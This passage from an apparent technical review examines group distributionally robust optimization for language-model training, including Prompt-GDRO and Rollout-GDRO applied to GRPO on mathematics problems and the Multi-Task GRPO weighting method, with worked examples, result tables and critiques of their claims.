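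Most of STaR-DRO's advantage over group DRO came from frequent codes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, both methods had an average loss of 0.286 on rare codes, while on frequent codes STaR-DRO reached 0.309 and group DRO 0.332. The update rule may be part of the reason, because it sets a_g to zero for any group absent from the batch, and batches held only three sentences. A group that appears in a tenth of the batches would need ten times the relative difficulty of one that appears in all of them to gain as much weight. This did little harm here because the frequent codes were also the harder ones. If rare groups are hard, a developer should leave absent groups out of the update or correct for how often they appear.

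### Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

In GRPO, the model samples several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one of four answers is correct, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

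Panaganti and colleagues group problems by how well the model currently does on them. They track each problem's pass@8, which is how often at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, and use it to assign the problem to one of ten bins. A problem changes bins only when its pass@8 crosses a boundary by a set margin, which prevents it from switching back and forth by chance.

Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages of each bin's problems by the exponential weight described earlier, computed from a moving average of the bin's GRPO loss and capped at 15. The weight moved towards bins with pass@8 between 60% and 90%, not simply towards the least-solved problems. The problems in these bins are still hard, because the model gets only 11% to 25% of single answers right if answers to a problem are independent.

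The model can also learn from these problems, because at those success rates 37% to 68% of sets of four answers contain both right and wrong ones. In the lowest bin, where pass@8 is under 10%, at most 5% of sets do. When the answers in a set are all right or all wrong, each has an advantage of zero, so multiplying it by a larger weight does not help.

Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model samples for each problem, not the advantages. The number can range from 2 to 12 depending on the bin, but the average must stay at 4. A bandit algorithm sets the numbers, and a penalty per answer rises when the model exceeds that average. The paper's analysis shows that the training signal is least noisy when the number of answers is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is 2 and 6 answers, which lowers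 the average noise variance by 20% compared with 4 each. Extra answers also make it more likely that the model learns something from a hard problem. If the model gets 5% of answers right, a set of 4 contains both right and wrong answers 19% of the time, and a set of 12 does so 46% of the time.

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and compared each method with plain GRPO.

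| Pass@8, % (relative gain over GRPO) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74 | 55.68 (9.74%) | 56.14 (10.64%) |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 (13.13%) | 62.27 (10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 (8.96%) | 67.75 (9.20%) |

The gains were between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. Both methods also raised the average accuracy of single answers on all six benchmarks at every size, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Prompt-GDRO raised the smallest model's accuracy on one benchmark from 14.56% to 14.61%. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat. The researchers tested the two methods separately, so nobody knows whether their gains would add up.

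Some of the claims about how Rollout-GDRO allocates answers cannot be right as stated. The paper reports that the 4-billion-parameter model at one point generated over 80% of its answers for bins containing less than 20% of the problems. With an average of 4 answers per problem and a limit of 12, those bins could receive at most 60% of the answers. The figure probably compares answers per problem across bins, without counting how many problems each bin contains.

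It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires an adversary. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that GRPO already gives most influence to problems with intermediate success rates, and studies fixed formulas that give more influence to problems with low success rates. These formulas need no bins or learned weights. They are a fixed alternative to Prompt-GDRO, as upweighting is to group DRO, and comparing them with Prompt-GDRO would show whether adapting the weights is worth the added complexity.

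### What is lost when the groups change

When the groups are countries or hospitals, the group DRO guarantee protects particular people. Difficulty bins have no fixed members, so a low loss on every current bin is weak evidence that the model does well on, say, geometry problems, which may be scattered across all ten bins. If those problems are rare in each bin, the average loss in every bin can stay low even if the model fails on them.

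The largest bin loss is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose the lowest bin contains 100 problems and the model learns to solve 60 of them. Those 60 move to higher bins, while the remaining 40 still have a pass@8 below 10%, by definition. The lowest bin's loss therefore stays high until the bin is empty, even though the model has improved. If the 100 problems were a fixed group, the group's success rate would have risen.

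Changing the bins also changes the standard against which the adversary is judged. The usual proof compares the adversary's choices with the best fixed group weights in hindsight. When the bins change, a fixed weight on the third bin applies to different problems at different times. The moving average for that bin still reflects problems that have left, so the new members may need more or less weight than that average suggests. Panaganti and colleagues' analysis assumes that the bins are fixed, which is true only within a single step.

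*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with using GRPO's loss to weight groups. The loss can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong, so it cannot be used to identify the group on which the model does worst. The advantages for a problem always average zero, so just before an update the loss is near zero for every problem, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Prompt-GDRO computes its weights from this loss, so they may be useful without measuring failure, which would be consistent with the larger weights it gives partly solved problems.

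The multi-task method avoids both difficulties by keeping the groups fixed and using rewards to set the weights. Its groups are tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and finding the rule that transforms a string. Giving weight only to the task with the lowest reward worked badly. The weight moved quickly to one task and stayed there until another became worse, which left the arithmetic puzzles with almost none. The final version also takes into account how fast each task is improving, so a weak task that is already improving gets less extra weight.

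The program also corrects for problems the model learns nothing from because its answers to them are all right or all wrong. Suppose a batch is half string puzzles and half logic puzzles, and this happens with 80% of the string puzzles but only 20% of the logic puzzles. Only a fifth of the useful problems would then be string puzzles, so the program keeps sampling until the useful problems match the intended weights.

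With nine tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on the worst task to 46.3%, 16 points above plain GRPO. This was also 6 points above DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards problems that provide no training signal but does not rebalance the tasks. Settings that put more emphasis on the worst task lowered average accuracy, the usual trade-off in group DRO. The results are better evidence of robustness than pass@8 averages because they measure accuracy on the worst of several fixed groups. However, they cover only tasks in the training mixture, and the method relies on answers that a program can check.

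A developer who trains with difficulty bins can still get some of this evidence by labelling a held-out set with fixed groups, such as topics or sources, and measuring accuracy on each. The developer can then use the bins for training and the fixed groups to check whether the model has improved less on some topics than on others.
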